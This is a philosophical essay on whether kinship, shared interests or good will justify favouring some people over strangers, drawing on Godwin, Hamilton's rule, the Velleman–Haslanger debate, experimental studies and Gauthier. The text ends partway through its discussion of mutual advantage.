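# Kinship, Shared Interests or Good Will: Whom Morality Lets Us Favour

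## The question, and three grounds for caring more about some people

Partiality is the special concern people have for themselves and those close to them, and philosophers have argued about it since Aristotle wrote on friendship. Most parents spend far more on their own children than on anyone else's and think they are right to. Most would also agree that no one's life matters more, morally, than anyone else's. It is not obvious how both beliefs can be true. Defenders of special concern usually point to a fact about the other person: she is a relative, her fortunes are tied to one's own, or she has treated one well. Any one of these can hold without the other two, so an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

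### Godwin's fire

The most notorious attack on special concern came from William Godwin (1756–1836), the English founder of philosophical anarchism, in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, published in February 1793. Godwin imagined a burning building from which only one of two people can be rescued, either a chambermaid or Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, who is just conceiving his novel *Telemachus*. Godwin would save Fénelon because of the good the book will do, not because of his rank. *Telemachus* will cure thousands of readers of "some error, vice and consequent unhappiness", and each of them will then improve other people. All these people count because the rescue affects them, even though they are not in the building. Godwin thought the chambermaid herself ought to choose to die rather than let Fénelon die.

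Godwin then supposed that the chambermaid was "my wife, my mother or my benefactor" and held that the answer stays the same. Troy Jollimore quotes the passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), which he revised in September 2026. Godwin asked what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could overturn a truth about whose life is worth more. He argued that a mother may be a fool or a liar, and that being his mother does not make her any less of one.

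If the argument works, kinship is not a ground for favouring anyone. Godwin expected the objection that a child owes gratitude to the mother who looked after him in infancy. As Lamb explains in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006), Godwin takes gratitude to be a preference for someone on the ground that I was the one who received the benefit, and he holds that it is "no part of either justice or virtue". Someone who knows his own mother's qualities but has never heard of Fénelon's may be excused for preferring her, but he is still mistaken. Later editions replaced the chambermaid with a valet, and the wife and mother with a brother and father, but kept the benefactor and the argument. On Lamb's reading, Godwin maintained the argument even in his 1801 reply to critics.

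Philosophers usually cite Godwin as a crude utilitarian, for whom only the total of good results matters. Lamb finds a second reason in the text, that moral worth deserves recognition whatever its results. This matters less for special concern than one might expect. A benefactor may well be virtuous, but everybody has the same reason to recognise that virtue, including people the benefactor never helped.

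Godwin is right that the chambermaid's being my mother would not change which life is more valuable, but his argument also needs a claim about what I ought to do. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, stated the two claims separately. The first is that no person's good is more important than another's from the point of view of the universe, and the second is that a rational being must aim at the good generally and not merely at some part of it. Thomas Nagel, as Jollimore reports, accepts the first claim but doubts that it should govern all our practical reasoning, since each of us also has a life of our own to live. Someone who agrees with Nagel can accept everything Godwin says about the value of Fénelon's life and still rescue the mother.

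The fire also combines two separate issues, the ranking of lives by literary output and the moral weight of the word "my". One can find the first appalling and still wonder about the second. If two equally useful chambermaids were in the building and one was your mother, Godwin's calculation would favour neither, so you could save your mother without doing less good overall. The hard cases are those where a stranger loses more than the favoured person gains. Such cases also arise in everyday life. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries can prevent deaths from hunger and disease by giving money away. If he is right, an ordinary parent's spending decides who lives and who dies as surely as the choice made by Godwin's rescuer.

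### Partiality, impartiality and the kinds of reason behind them

Impartiality is a less unified notion than it sounds. Bernard Gert defined a person as impartial in a given respect and toward a given group if and only if it makes no difference to what she does in that respect which members of the group gain or lose. Jollimore gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among the job candidates, but these are different practices because she judges candidates on merit, which has no bearing on how she cares for her children. She also prefers her own children to everybody else's. We therefore can't say whether she is impartial without specifying in what respect and toward whom.

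Impartiality does not require adding up benefits. John Taurek denied that benefits to different people can be added together. He held that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, since that gives each of the six an equal chance.

Numbers usually make the disagreement easier to see. A person's *weight* is the number by which an agent multiplies that person's benefit when choosing what to do. Let a stranger's weight be 1. Partiality is then giving someone a weight above 1 because of their relation to oneself, and negative partiality is giving someone, such as an enemy, a weight below 1 for the same sort of reason. Lange suggests in *The Ethics of Partiality*, a survey of the field, that a person might permissibly give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger. This requires giving the friend a weight above 2.5. Some philosophers also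 think that a person may give one unit to a stranger instead of three to an adversary, which requires giving the adversary a weight below one third. These figures are only illustrations.

Weights also leave out how much a person must give up to help someone. Most people think that a parent may have to risk her life for her own drowning child but need not do so for a stranger's, and comparing the two children will not show how much she must risk for either. Whether she may harm a bystander to help her sister is another separate question.

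Partiality is philosophically awkward because of the kind of reason it seems to rest on. Diane Jeske gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*. Peter and Paul could each buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives both of them a reason to buy it, and philosophers call such a reason *agent-neutral*. If Peter is Mary's friend, he arguably has another reason, which Paul lacks. This second reason is *agent-relative*, which on Nagel's definition means that its general form must refer to the person who has it ("she is *my* friend").

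Physical nearness does not pass this test, although people often list it among the things that make someone's claim on us special. A passer-by on the riverbank must help the drowning swimmer, but so would anyone else who stood there, and so would someone miles away who could start a rescue machine by pressing a button. Nearness determines who can help, but friendship is supposed to do more than that.

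A *special obligation* is a duty that a person owes to some people but not to everyone. Suppose a woman in a bar knows that someone has poisoned her neighbour's drink. She must warn him, but this is not a special obligation. Anyone who knew would have to do the same, simply because he is the kind of being whose life matters. Now suppose she has promised to remind him, whenever he orders a drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. Her duty to remind him is a special obligation, because it comes from her promise and not from the kind of being he is.

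Morality may permit partiality without requiring it. A drummer is permitted to spend the evening practising even when she could do more good elsewhere, but she would do no wrong by giving up the drums. A father, by contrast, would wrong his children if he stopped feeding them in order to feed others. Lange distinguishes four possible views: that no partiality is defensible (Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* is the most forceful case for this), that morality only ever permits it, that morality only ever requires it, and that morality sometimes permits it and sometimes requires it. Lange thinks most people hold the last view.

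The most important distinction in the debate is between *first-order* impartiality, which means treating everyone alike in each decision, and *second-order* impartiality, which means choosing rules or habits from a standpoint that counts everyone alike. A mother who follows a rule that parents should look after their own children is partial in her daily decisions. But someone might impartially choose that rule over others because it works out best for all children, counting each child equally. Godwin wanted a strong form of first-order impartiality, as Mark Philp notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000).

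### What divides the theories

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jollimore uses that distinction to classify the main positions. *Strict impartialists*, such as Godwin, require first-order impartiality at all times. *Fundamental impartialists* allow people to favour their families and friends, but only if one can justify this from a standpoint of equal concern for all. Jollimore puts Kantians in this group, along with contractualists (who derive morality from rules that people could agree on) and rule consequentialists (who judge rules by their results and acts by the rules). *Moderate partialists* want judges and umpires to be impartial, but hold that some admirable partiality needs no justification from equal concern. Hardly anybody is a strict partialist, who would deny that impartiality has any moral role.

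So the issue is whether there is any morally admirable partiality that cannot be reduced to impartial concern. Jollimore offers this as a suggestive way to distinguish "partialists" from "impartialists", but warns against generalising about what either group thinks, which seems wise given how varied the theories are.

A fundamental impartialist and a moderate partialist may bring up their children in exactly the same way, but their disagreement shows when circumstances change. Jeske considers someone who can give either x units of good to a friend or x + 1 to a complete stranger, with no further effects on anyone's character or on the friendship. A consequentialist who judges each act by its results has to help the stranger. Favouring the friend only requires multiplying the friend's good by more than (x + 1)/x, which is 1.1 when the friend would gain ten units and the stranger eleven. Most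 people find such a small preference obviously acceptable.

Some consequentialists try to accommodate our reasons to favour friends by counting people's care for their own friends as a good in itself. Jeske replies that this makes the care valuable wherever it occurs. If my neighbour's friendships are better than mine, and I could do more to sustain hers than my own, I ought to work on hers. Most people don't think the reason friendship gives them could require them to neglect their friends for the sake of somebody else's friendships. Theories that choose rules instead of judging single acts can escape this result, so the objection counts against only one kind of impartialism.

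### Three grounds and a dose of medicine

Partialists have to say which relations justify favouring someone, and so do impartialists who allow any favouring. The *ground* of special concern is the fact that is supposed to justify caring more about a person. *Kinship* is relatedness by descent, whether or not the relatives have ever shared a home. *Shared interests* exist where one person's gains and losses are tied to another's, through dependence, cooperation or membership of the same body. *Intentions toward oneself* are the good or ill will that the other person has shown toward the person deciding.

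Godwin's list covers all three grounds. The benefactor has shown good will and need have no other connection to the person he helped. A wife is normally not a blood relation, but she and her husband prosper or suffer together. A mother usually has all three grounds, since she is kin, has lived in the same household as her child, and has spent years taking trouble for the child's sake. Strong feelings about mothers therefore do little to show which ground matters. Someone can be certain that he should carry his mother out of the fire without saying whether this is because she bore him, because their lives are joined, or because she was good to him. Friendship does not involve descent, but it still combines the other two grounds, since friends usually depend on each other and wish each other well.

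Philosophers who try to explain special obligations by more basic duties also rely on other grounds, especially promises. In Lange's list, they appeal to promises and contracts, gratitude to benefactors, help for people whom we have made vulnerable to us, and general beneficence. Gratitude is a response to good will, and vulnerability is a form of dependence, but nothing on the list corresponds to descent. Anyone who thinks that kinship matters in itself will probably have to say that nothing more basic explains why it matters, which is a harder position to defend.

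To pull the grounds apart one needs a case in which each turns up alone. Say that you own a single dose of medicine. (If you were a pharmacist handing out a hospital's supply, the job itself would forbid favours on almost anyone's view.) The dose would give a stranger 6 units of benefit. Alternatively it would give 4 units to one of three other people:

- a half-brother you have never met
- a business partner whose ruin would be yours
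- a former neighbour who once took a risk for your sake

The half-brother is kin and has neither helped nor harmed you. The partner is no relative and went into business with you purely for the money. The neighbour has moved away, and nothing that happens to him now will affect you. In each case you favour the person over the stranger only if 4 times their weight is more than 6, which means a weight above 1.5. A strict impartialist gives the stranger the dose every time. Others may think that only one of the three has a weight above 1.5, or that you may favour the neighbour but need not.

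If the partner recovers, you avoid a loss, and an impartialist will count that loss like anyone else's. If it were worth 3 units, helping him would produce 7 units in all, against 6 for helping the stranger, so he would get the medicine without any partiality, with every weight still at 1. The figure of 1.5 applies only to the 4 units that go to the partner himself and excludes your own stake.

A survey of a few thousand people could easily measure the weights they use in this case. The results would be useful, but they would not show which weights are justified. Facts about behaviour can still bear on the moral question. James Griffin argued that "natural, perhaps genetic" partiality puts some acts beyond the motives of a normal human being, and that morality cannot require what people cannot do. That might excuse the rescuer who is unable to leave his mother in the fire. It does much less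 to excuse someone who favours an unknown half-brother, since most people could easily give the medicine to the stranger instead.

Simon Keller goes further. He thinks that when people act from love for someone close to them, "our motives can sometimes be guides to our reasons", and that it would be depressing to learn that they were systematically wrong about why they should care. Those who reduce special obligations to more basic duties deny that what moves people must also be what justifies them. Lange describes the two sides as at an impasse.

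## Kinship as a ground for special concern

Of the three people you might give the medicine to instead of the stranger, the unknown half-brother is the hardest to justify favouring, because descent is his only connection with you. Evolutionary biology explains very well why animals, including humans, tend to favour their relatives, but it does not settle whether they ought to. The moral arguments for favouring someone because of descent are much weaker than the biological explanation.

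### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers help their siblings. Each act of help costs the carrier some offspring, so one might expect the gene to die out. But the sibling may have inherited the same gene, and the sibling's extra offspring can then pass it on. Let C be the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring. Let r be their relatedness, which is the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of the gene from a shared ancestor. The gene spreads when

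r × B > C

For full siblings r is 0.5, because whichever parent gave you the gene had an even chance of giving it to your sister too. A half-sister shares only one parent with you. There is a 0.5 chance that your copy came from that parent and a 0.5 chance that the parent also passed it to her, so r is 0.25. If helping means one fewer offspring for you and three more for your relative, the gene spreads when the relative is a full sibling, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. For a half-sibling, 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so selection works against helping. Selection would favour helping a half-sibling only if the benefit were more than 4 offspring, and a cousin only if it were more than 8. Any two humans share nearly all their DNA, but this doesn't change the result, because a gene that everyone carries cannot become more common.

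People's behaviour roughly fits the view that closer kinship is a ground for greater concern. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which people were more willing to help closer relatives, and kept up an uncomfortable exercise for longer when a close relative got the reward. But close relatives have usually also lived together and helped each other, so these results do not show that descent alone made the difference.

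There is good reason to doubt that our concern for others tracks genetic relatedness itself, because nobody can see another person's genes. *Human Kin Detection* (Bressan and Kramer, 2015) explains that we rely on cues, such as whether our mother reared the other person, whether they grew up in our home, and whether they look or smell like us. A girl brought up with an adopted brother will probably come to love him as a brother, although their genetic relatedness (r) is zero, but she will feel nothing for a half-brother she has never heard of, with whom her r is 0.25.

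Hamilton's rule explains a motive but does not by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. Bressan and Kramer list helping kin alongside spite, which in biology means hurting non-kin at a cost to oneself. If we had a reason to do whatever selection favoured, we would sometimes have a reason to be spiteful. The rule would also make a bad moral principle. It gives the agent a weight of 1, a full sibling 0.5 and an unrelated stranger 0, so nobody should ever give up anything for a stranger. If you have an identical twin, her daughter is as closely related to you as your own, but hardly anyone thinks you owe the two girls the same care. Some philosophers go further and argue that the evolutionary origin of family feeling discredits it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

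### Velleman and Haslanger on knowing one's relatives

Anyone who claims that descent matters morally has to explain what is good about it. David Velleman (2005), in *Family History*, argued that our biological relatives give us knowledge of ourselves that is hard to get in any other way. He was objecting to anonymous sperm and egg donation.

Velleman thinks that much of a person's self-knowledge is a sense of being "like this", which he would recognise in a double but could not put into words. Relatives tend to resemble us in temperament and manner as well as looks, often in respects that are hard to change. We learn by watching them what we are like and what someone like us can make of his life. A donor's written profile cannot replace this, because words do not capture the resemblance. Family history also helps people make sense of their lives. Velleman's great-grandmother signed his grandfather's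 birth certificate with an x, and he sees his academic career as the outcome of her family's search for something better.

He concludes that people who have a child by an anonymous donor deliberately deprive that child of a basic good. He treats adoption differently, since adoptive parents take in a child who already exists and whose biological parents cannot or should not raise it. He still thinks that, other things being equal, biological parents should raise their own children. An essay in the online journal Public Discourse (2014) went further and claimed that the genetic connection in itself makes a biological parent's love irreplaceable, much as a dead spouse's love is. The comparison seems to me to fail, because marriage makes a spouse's love irreplaceable, and a genetic parent who has never met the child has no comparable relationship with the child.

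Sally Haslanger, who had adopted two children and worked to stay close to their birth families, replied to Velleman in *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009). She mainly asks what it means to call knowing one's biological relatives a "basic good". If a basic good is something people need for a minimally good life, knowing one's relatives does not qualify, since many people manage without it. If it is merely helpful, withholding it need not be wrong. Giving all her savings to the homeless man she passes on her way to work would help him, but she does not wrong him by keeping them. Velleman therefore needs an intermediate claim, that people can have a decent life without knowing their relatives but not a good one. Haslanger rejects this because she knows many adoptees who have good lives.

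Haslanger also thinks Velleman exaggerates how much we learn from relatives. Friends, fictional characters and adoptive families show us what we are like too, and we must already know something about ourselves to tell who resembles us. The resemblances people notice also depend on what they expect to see. A friend once told Haslanger that she and her son Isaac look alike, which nobody had mentioned before. The friend said people don't look for a likeness because Isaac is Black and Haslanger is white.

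Research on adoptees gives Velleman little support. He cites a review estimating that about half of them search for their birth parents at some point, which suggests that many people care about their origins. But Haslanger cites a study that found no significant differences in behaviour and characteristics between adoptees and matched children living with their biological parents. In a study of adults, adoptees who had searched had lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression, and they accounted for most of the differences between adoptees and their peers. It is unclear whether these problems led to the searching or resulted from it. Other research suggests that many searchers want information, not necessarily a relationship.

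Velleman told Haslanger in correspondence that he was writing about what we owe to people we are thinking of creating, which differs from what we owe to people who already exist. This is a fair answer to some of her examples, because it might be wrong to create a child who will lack something even if most people who lack it do well. But he still thinks that adoptees are at a disadvantage because they lack biological ties, and Haslanger's evidence counts against that. She allows that ignorance of one's origins can be a real handicap in a society that attaches such importance to them. Adam Smith similarly observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. Haslanger would rather change what people expect of families than make every family fit the expectation.

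Velleman's argument concerns a benefit people get from knowing their relatives. Even if it is entirely sound, it does not show that relatives' interests deserve extra weight. A sperm donor who has spent years getting to know his genetic daughter has provided that benefit, but it does not follow that he should rescue her before a stranger. If he should, their years together are a more obvious explanation than their genetic connection.

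### Causing a child to exist, and not choosing one's family

Another argument is that parents must look after their child because they brought a helpless being into existence. In a 2008 paper that Haslanger quotes, Velleman compares having children to pushing them into the deep end of a swimming pool, which people shouldn't do unless they are willing to get wet. Haslanger answers that it is enough to have arranged for somebody to jump in. Cholbi, in *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, holds that procreating a child is typically enough to become its parent, and stresses that procreating is something a person does and not merely a causal relation.

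The usual objection is that too many people help cause a child's existence. Brake and Cutas (2025), in *What Do We Owe Our Genetic Relatives?*, point out that when a clinic uses donated sperm, its staff and the intended parents may be more directly responsible for the conception than the donor is, because they decide when it happens and which sperm and egg to combine. Anyone who thinks that causing a child to exist creates a duty for the donor must explain why it doesn't create one for the embryologist.

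The bigger difficulty here is that this argument concerns procreative acts rather than kinship. Suppose a clinic mistakenly conceives a child with sperm that a cancer patient had stored for his own later use. He is the child's genetic father, but he did not choose to create this child and did nothing to bring the conception about. If parental duties come from procreative acts, he probably has none. The duties would also run only from parents to children, since we do not cause our parents or siblings to exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* accordingly lists the causal view of parental obligation separately from the biological one.

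Kinship also differs from friendship and promising in that nobody chooses it. Diane Jeske sets out the resulting objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based on *voluntarism*, the view that a person can acquire special obligations only through her own voluntary acts. Promises meet this condition, and friendships can too, because friends gradually commit themselves through many small voluntary acts. But being someone's sister is a matter of luck, and it is not clear why luck should give one person duties that others don't have. Jeske argues that pointing to the duties that come with the role of sister doesn't answer the objection, because people also attached duties to the role of concentration-camp commandant, and those expectations gave the commandant no moral reason to meet them.

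This objection applies to adoption as much as to descent. An adopted child did not choose his parents either, so if the lack of choice cancels a genetic son's duties to his parents, it cancels an adopted son's as well. Jeske acknowledges that voluntarism leaves out most of the family duties people believe in. The objection also counts only against duties, so a woman who never chose to have a brother might still be permitted to favour him.

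Niko Kolodny looked for an explanation that would cover unchosen ties, including those between siblings and of a child to its parents. As Brewer-Davis explains, Kolodny began with single encounters. If someone helps you on a journey, you have a reason to be grateful and to return the favour. A traveller who gets help from many people along the way can repay each of them and move on, but one who gets the same help from a single companion throughout has a reason for lasting, open-ended concern. In what Kolodny calls *resonance*, a long history with one person calls for a response similar to the one its single episodes call for, but which also reflects the importance of having shared the whole history with her.

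This account fits parents and children well. A father who has fed and comforted his daughter for fifteen years has a long history with her, whether or not he is her genetic father. Kolodny seems to leave some room for descent as well. Brake and Cutas note that philosophers cite him for the view that sperm and egg donors should remain open to a relationship with their genetic offspring. This modest demand gives donors a reason to start a relationship. If they do, most of their later reasons to favour the child will come from what happens between them.

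### Four cases

An *adopted child* shares a family life with its parents but is not descended from them. If parents could favour their children only because of descent, adoptive parents would have no ground for favouring theirs, and almost nobody believes that. Descent and upbringing might both count, with either being enough. But if descent adds anything to upbringing, then parents who have brought up one adopted and one genetic child from birth, and who have a single dose of medicine that would help either child equally, should lean towards the genetic child. Most people would be appalled if they did. Maung argues that adoptive parents form biological ties with their children too, since bringing up a child has lasting effects on its development. That seems plausible, but such a tie is not descent.

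The reverse is true of an *unknown half-sibling*, such as a half-brother you discover through a DNA-testing site. Brake and Cutas argue that if people have a claim to know their sperm donors for the sake of self-knowledge, they probably have similar claims on half-siblings, aunts and cousins, any of whom may resemble them more than the donor does. This argument applies to Velleman's theory and to a more cautious one from Daniel Groll (2021), which holds that donors should respond to the interest that many donor-conceived people in fact have in knowing where they come from. Knowing a relative's name or meeting him once would not be enough, because to learn about yourself from someone you have to see him repeatedly and talk fairly intimately, which amounts to having a relationship with him.

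Defenders of such claims must therefore accept either that people can have a moral claim to a relationship with someone they have never met, or that the interest in self-knowledge is too weak to support a claim even against donors. Brake and Cutas describe a woman so distressed by a parent's infidelity that she cannot open herself to her half-sibling. Perhaps you should at least answer your half-brother's letter. But answering a letter is a small burden, and none of the arguments so far comes close to showing that you may give him the medicine when a stranger would gain more from it.

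An abusive parent may be both a genetic parent and the person who brought the child up. Kolodny thinks that a history of abuse gives the victim reason to feel resentment and demand reparation, but not reason for partiality. Brewer-Davis objects that resonance alone does not explain this, because a history of cruelty is also a history of encounters. She adds that "partiality" can mean only favourable treatment or, more widely, acting on any reason that a relationship gives us, including a victim's reason to demand reparation from her father in particular.

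Whichever sense one prefers, the abuse does not change the father's relatedness to his daughter. If descent gave her a reason to favour him, she would still have that reason and could only say that other reasons outweigh it. Another woman's stepfather might have treated her just as badly. If descent counts, the genetic daughter owes her father something more than this woman owes her stepfather, and it is hard to think what that would be. Velleman's argument gives the daughter a reason to find out about her father, since he holds that biological origins "needn't be worth embracing in order to be worth knowing", but that is not a reason to favour him.

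Finally, suppose two couples take home *babies switched at birth*, and the hospital discovers the mistake ten years later. Each couple has brought up the other's genetic child. Relatedness favours the child they have never met, but the cues that Bressan and Kramer describe mostly favour the child they have brought up, and few parents would agree to swap. They might well want to meet their genetic child and help if he were in trouble. Descent could be the reason, but so could the years they lost with him, or the fact that each family is caring for the other's child.

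But if the hospital had noticed the mistake within an hour, nearly everyone would want the couples to exchange the babies. Of the four cases, this one gives the most support to descent. Haslanger considers a similar case, in which two families are alike in every significant respect except that a newborn is the biological child of one of them. She agrees that the baby should go to its biological parents, but thinks this may be because of their rights and not because it is better for the child. The mother has also carried the baby for nine months, so they already have some history together, and both parents have made plans for it. Descent may still help to settle who brings up a baby when nobody has begun to, but that is a much smaller role than giving relatives greater weight for life.

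### How people judge those who pass over a relative

McManus and colleagues tried to measure how much kinship matters to people without the usual family life. They recruited Americans online to read short stories about someone who helps a stranger or a relative. In one story, John helps a new neighbour move her furniture in. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In another version, a stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one of them. The last three studies also included stories in which he helps nobody and stays at home playing video games. After reading, the participants rated how good a person John was.

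| Study | Participants | Scale | Helps the only person there (stranger / relative) | Helps one of two (stranger / relative) | Fails to help (stranger / relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 1–7 | 6.27 / 6.07 | 4.91 / 5.35 | not tested |
| 2 | 193 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.02 | 3.07 / 3.38 | not tested |
| 3 | 304 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.14* | 3.02 / 3.45 | 2.21 / 2.06 |
| 4 | 305 | 1–9 | 7.73 / 7.63* | 5.80 / 6.35 | 4.80 / 4.28 |
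| 5, ordinary settings | 192 | 1–7 | 6.22 / 6.05* | 4.56 / 5.33 | 3.81 / 3.34 |
| 5, impartial roles | 196 | 1–7 | 6.05 / 5.75 | 4.65 / 4.30 | 3.32 / 3.33* |

*Average ratings of moral goodness. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.*

When only one person needed help, people thought slightly better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. The difference was significant in the first two studies and in a pooled analysis of all five. But when a stranger and a relative both needed help, people thought less of someone who helped the stranger instead of the relative. They also judged ignoring a relative more harshly than ignoring a stranger.

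Obligation explains this pattern well. Participants in the fourth study also rated how far the person had fulfilled an obligation. Someone who helped the stranger instead of the relative scored 5.20 out of 9, while someone who did the reverse scored 6.27. People get extra credit for helping a stranger because they don't owe her help, but they get less of it if they neglect a cousin to do so. The preference for relatives disappeared when the job called for impartiality. People thought better of a professor who made time for an unknown student than of one who made time for her cousin's daughter instead.

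The effects are modest. In ordinary settings, people who passed over a relative for a stranger still scored above the neutral midpoint on every scale that had one, so participants thought them less good but not bad. The stories did not make the stranger's need greater than the relative's. When two people would benefit equally, giving the relative's interests any weight above 1 is enough to favour the relative, so a preference for the cousin could reflect a weight of 1.01 or 2. McManus and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ outside the United States. They expect a larger preference for relatives in cultures with stronger family duties, where some people might regard helping strangers as a misuse of scarce resources. They also cite evidence that children direct more resources to family than to strangers, which suggests that ideas about family obligation develop early.

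McManus and colleagues described the relatives as near-strangers to isolate the effect of relatedness, and most were no closer than cousins. But calling someone a cousin also identifies them as family. The studies never compared a genetic cousin with an adopted one, so participants may have been responding to family membership rather than descent.

Beverley and Beebe, in *Blood is Thick but Unique Ability is Thicker*, come closer to testing descent alone. They used a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a child conceived with donated sperm needs a bone-marrow transplant and the mother asks the sperm donor for help. Each of their 240 participants read one of eight versions of the story and rated the potential marrow donor's moral responsibility on a scale from 2 to 14, with a neutral midpoint of 8. The average rating was at the midpoint for the sperm donor and almost exactly there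 for an unrelated man on the other side of the country. Parents raising the child were rated well above the midpoint, even when they were not genetically related to the child.

Across all the stories, bringing up the child raised the rating by about 3.1 points and genetic relatedness raised it by about 1.5. The second effect is still large enough to matter, and genetic parents who were raising the child scored higher than parents without the genetic tie. Beverley and Beebe suspect that participants assumed a genetic parent was more likely to be the only suitable donor. Each story had only 30 participants, so the study could have missed a weak effect of descent. The egg-donor story also has an error as printed, because the clinic fertilises one of the mother's own eggs, which would leave the supposed donor unrelated to the child. The sperm-donor comparison does not have this problem.

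In a second experiment, Beverley and Beebe specified how many other people could help. Participants held the sperm donor responsible only when he was one of the few who could. On that view, he ought to give his marrow for the same reason the passer-by ought to help the drowning swimmer, and a stranger with matching marrow would have just as much reason to give it.

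## Shared interests as a ground for special concern

The business partner in the medicine case isn't related to you, but if he is ruined, you are too. People give this kind of reason for standing by a spouse, a crew or a firm, usually by saying that they are all in the same boat. It explains well why someone would help, but whether it justifies counting the partner's good for more than a stranger's depends partly on what "shared interests" means.

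Sharing an interest sometimes only means wanting the same outcome. Two strangers who support the same football club both want it to win on Saturday, but neither loses anything if the other falls ill. Wanting the same thing can also make people enemies. Kant repeated a remark attributed to Francis I of France, that he and Charles V wanted the same thing because both wanted Milan.

In other cases people depend on each other's welfare, as business partners do. The dependence can also be one-sided. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the example of animals that shelter under a tree. They have a stake in its survival because they need the shade, although the tree cannot notice or return their help.

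People can also take part in the same cooperative scheme, such as a cleaning rota or a tax system, without depending on each other individually. A taxpayer belongs to the same scheme as millions of others, but she will not notice if one of them goes bankrupt. Dependence and cooperation might both be grounds for special concern. Merely wanting the same outcome does not tie one person's gains to another's, and it is hard to see why a football fan should give the medicine to another fan just because both want the same team to win.

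### The interdependence rule

In 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts extended Hamilton's rule to helpers who are not related to the people they help. He replaced relatedness with the helper's *stake* in the recipient, which is roughly the share of the recipient's gain that comes back to the helper. If s is the stake, B the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the helper, helping pays when

s × B > C

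Suppose that helping a colleague lowers your welfare by 1 and raises hers by 3. If your stake in her is 0.4, you get back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so you gain overall by helping. If she is about to move to another firm and your stake in her falls to 0.2, you get back only 0.6, so you lose overall. She needs the help as much as before and would gain as much from it, but you now benefit less from her welfare. Once your stake drops below one third, the rule no longer favours helping her. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, similarly point out that someone who will soon leave a group has less stake in the people who stay.

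Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, illustrate interdependence with a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car rise and fall together, people in opposite cars rise only when the other falls, and someone standing on the ground is unaffected. Their examples of interdependence include couples with children, soldiers in the same unit, and Maasai herders in *osotua* partnerships, who must give each other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment. They define interdependence by its effect on how successfully organisms replicate their genes, so they count relatedness as one source of it. But a person's interests differ from success in replicating their genes. If you have a half-brother you don't know about, his children carry some of your genes, but your life may go just as well whether or not he prospers.

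The stake can also be negative, as between rivals. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, adds that it may exceed 1 for people past the age of having children, who can have a greater stake in somebody else than in themselves. Great need can make up for a small stake. If your stake in someone is 0.05, you still benefit overall from helping her when she gains more than twenty times what you lose.

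Your stake in someone's welfare also depends on how easily you could replace them. In Barclay's model, two partners trade favours over many rounds. Suppose your partner is worth 2 to you in each round and would probably last another ten rounds, so you would lose 20 if he died. Help that raises his chance of surviving by 0.05 is then worth 1 to you. But if you have a 0.8 chance of finding an equally good replacement, the same help is worth only 0.2, because you would bear the loss only one time in five. Barclay relates this to the "Banker's Paradox", that the people who most need help are often the worst credit risks.

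People seem to behave somewhat like this. Barclay describes experiments by Pleasant and Barclay in which participants played a repeated game. Each player could cooperate or cheat, and could sometimes help their partner anonymously. Participants were more willing to help a cooperative partner when the help kept that partner in the experiment than when it only increased the partner's earnings. They were less willing when a good replacement was available. Because the help was anonymous, they could not have given it for the sake of their reputation.

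Aristotle made a similar point about friendship. In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguished friendships based on usefulness from those based on pleasure or good character. People who are friends because they are useful to each other do not love each other for themselves, so they part when the advantage ends. He also thought these friendships produce the most quarrels, because both friends want more than they are getting. Aristotle was describing people's motives, whereas Roberts's rule concerns what evolution favours, but both imply that concern based on advantage will end when interests diverge.

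Like Hamilton's rule, this rule is not a moral principle. If helping your colleague costs you 1 and benefits her by 3, someone who counted you both equally would tell you to help, whatever your stake in her. Under the rule, you should not help if your stake is 0.2. So when your interests don't fully coincide, the rule requires less of you than impartial concern does.

Even when interests coincide, the rule doesn't show that the other person deserves extra weight. If your business partner's recovery would spare you a big enough loss, an impartial person would give him the medicine. But if it would save you only 1 unit, helping him would produce 5 units in all, and an impartial person would give the medicine to the stranger, who would gain 6. To favour your partner, you would need a reason to give extra weight to his good or your own. Your dependence on him isn't such a reason, because it affects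 only how much good the medicine does.

### Gauthier's bargain

Some philosophers try to derive morality itself from mutual advantage. Suppose two farmers could each help with the other's harvest. Help is worth 3 to the farmer who gets it and leaves the other 1 worse off. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. But a farmer who accepts help and then stays at home gains 3, while his neighbour loses 1. Staying at home always leaves a farmer 1 better off than helping, whatever the other does. In this situation, known as a *prisoner's dilemma*, two farmers who think only of their own gain will both stay at home and get 0 when they could each have had 2.

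The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that rational people would accept moral limits on pursuing their own interests because everyone does better when everyone accepts them. He recommended becoming a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps agreements with people who are likely to keep them too. Other people can often tell who is trustworthy and will cooperate only with those who are, so constrained maximisers get opportunities that cheats miss. Many critics doubt that this makes it rational for people to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more.

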